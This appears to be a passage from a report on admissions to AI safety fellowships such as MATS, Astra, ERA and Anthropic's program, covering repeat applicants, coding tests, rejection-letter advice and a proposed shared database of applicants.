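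yeedrag liked ERA's application process best of the seven but found its final interview difficult, because it required a good grasp of the safety field and of existential risk. The interviewer was Dave Banerjee of the policy nonprofit IAPS, whom Constellation lists as an Astra mentor. ERA and Astra run separate admissions, but they draw on some of the same people to judge and train newcomers.

Two anonymous applicants to Anthropic's fellowship in London in September 2025 described the process on Glassdoor, an employer review site. Neither received an offer. The first (Glassdoor, 2025) waited a month for a coding test and didn't pass. The program told this applicant by email that Anthropic would use the application, test score and written references to decide who advanced to three more rounds, starting with a 55-minute coding challenge, so references counted before any interview, at least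 in that round. The second (Glassdoor, 2026) described an initial screening, a vague and very difficult coding interview, and four or five further rounds.

The coding test the first applicant describes seems to be the same type that MATS used, from the same testing company, so preparing for MATS would have been useful practice for Anthropic. This gives people who apply to several programs an advantage unrelated to whom they know.

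Applicants also move between company programs and EA-founded ones. Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship both rejected one applicant whom OpenAI's safety researchers later accepted into their MATS stream for autumn 2026. That applicant had no machine learning experience on their résumé and thought a written research proposal had earned them the interview. Pivotal Research, a nonprofit program in London, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone.

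These accounts show that some people apply to more than one program, but not how many do. Successful applicants have more reason to write a long post, and nobody can check an anonymous review. yeedrag didn't apply to Anthropic, so even this detailed account leaves out the most important company program. Constellation could probably measure the overlap in applicants from its records.

### What happens after a rejection

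Many successful applicants to MATS had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but almost half of those ranked.

Returning applicants may have done better because they had improved, had learned how to write the application, or had come close enough the first time to think another try worthwhile. Whatever the reason, people who can keep applying have an advantage. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors' review, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. These figures don't really support the analyst's argument that returning applicants mainly did better at the early stages and that mentors then treated the two groups much alike.

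The steps rejected applicants take next may also bring them closer to the older network. MATS advises people to connect with the alignment community, join programs such as SPAR and build strong references. It also refers them to 80,000 Hours and the EA opportunities board. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, written by someone who had received several rejections, compares letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost half recommended BlueDot's courses, and many mentioned 80,000 Hours.

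Someone with no ties to effective altruism could therefore get one of these letters, take a BlueDot course and win a place a year later. A survey covering only earlier courses would put that person in the wrong group, so it should also cover when and how each person first became interested.

The post's author proposed that programs refer promising rejected applicants to one another, or keep a shared database of applicants and the reasons for their rejection. According to the author, someone is already building such a database, but it isn't public yet. One reader who had agreed to let organizations share their application data was invited to apply for jobs as a result. Sharing would save applicants from repeating hours of tests and could help those who narrowly missed a place, but it could also let one program's poor judgment of an unusual candidate influence all the others. The author also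 raised concerns about data protection law and questioned whether programs would trust each other's assessments.
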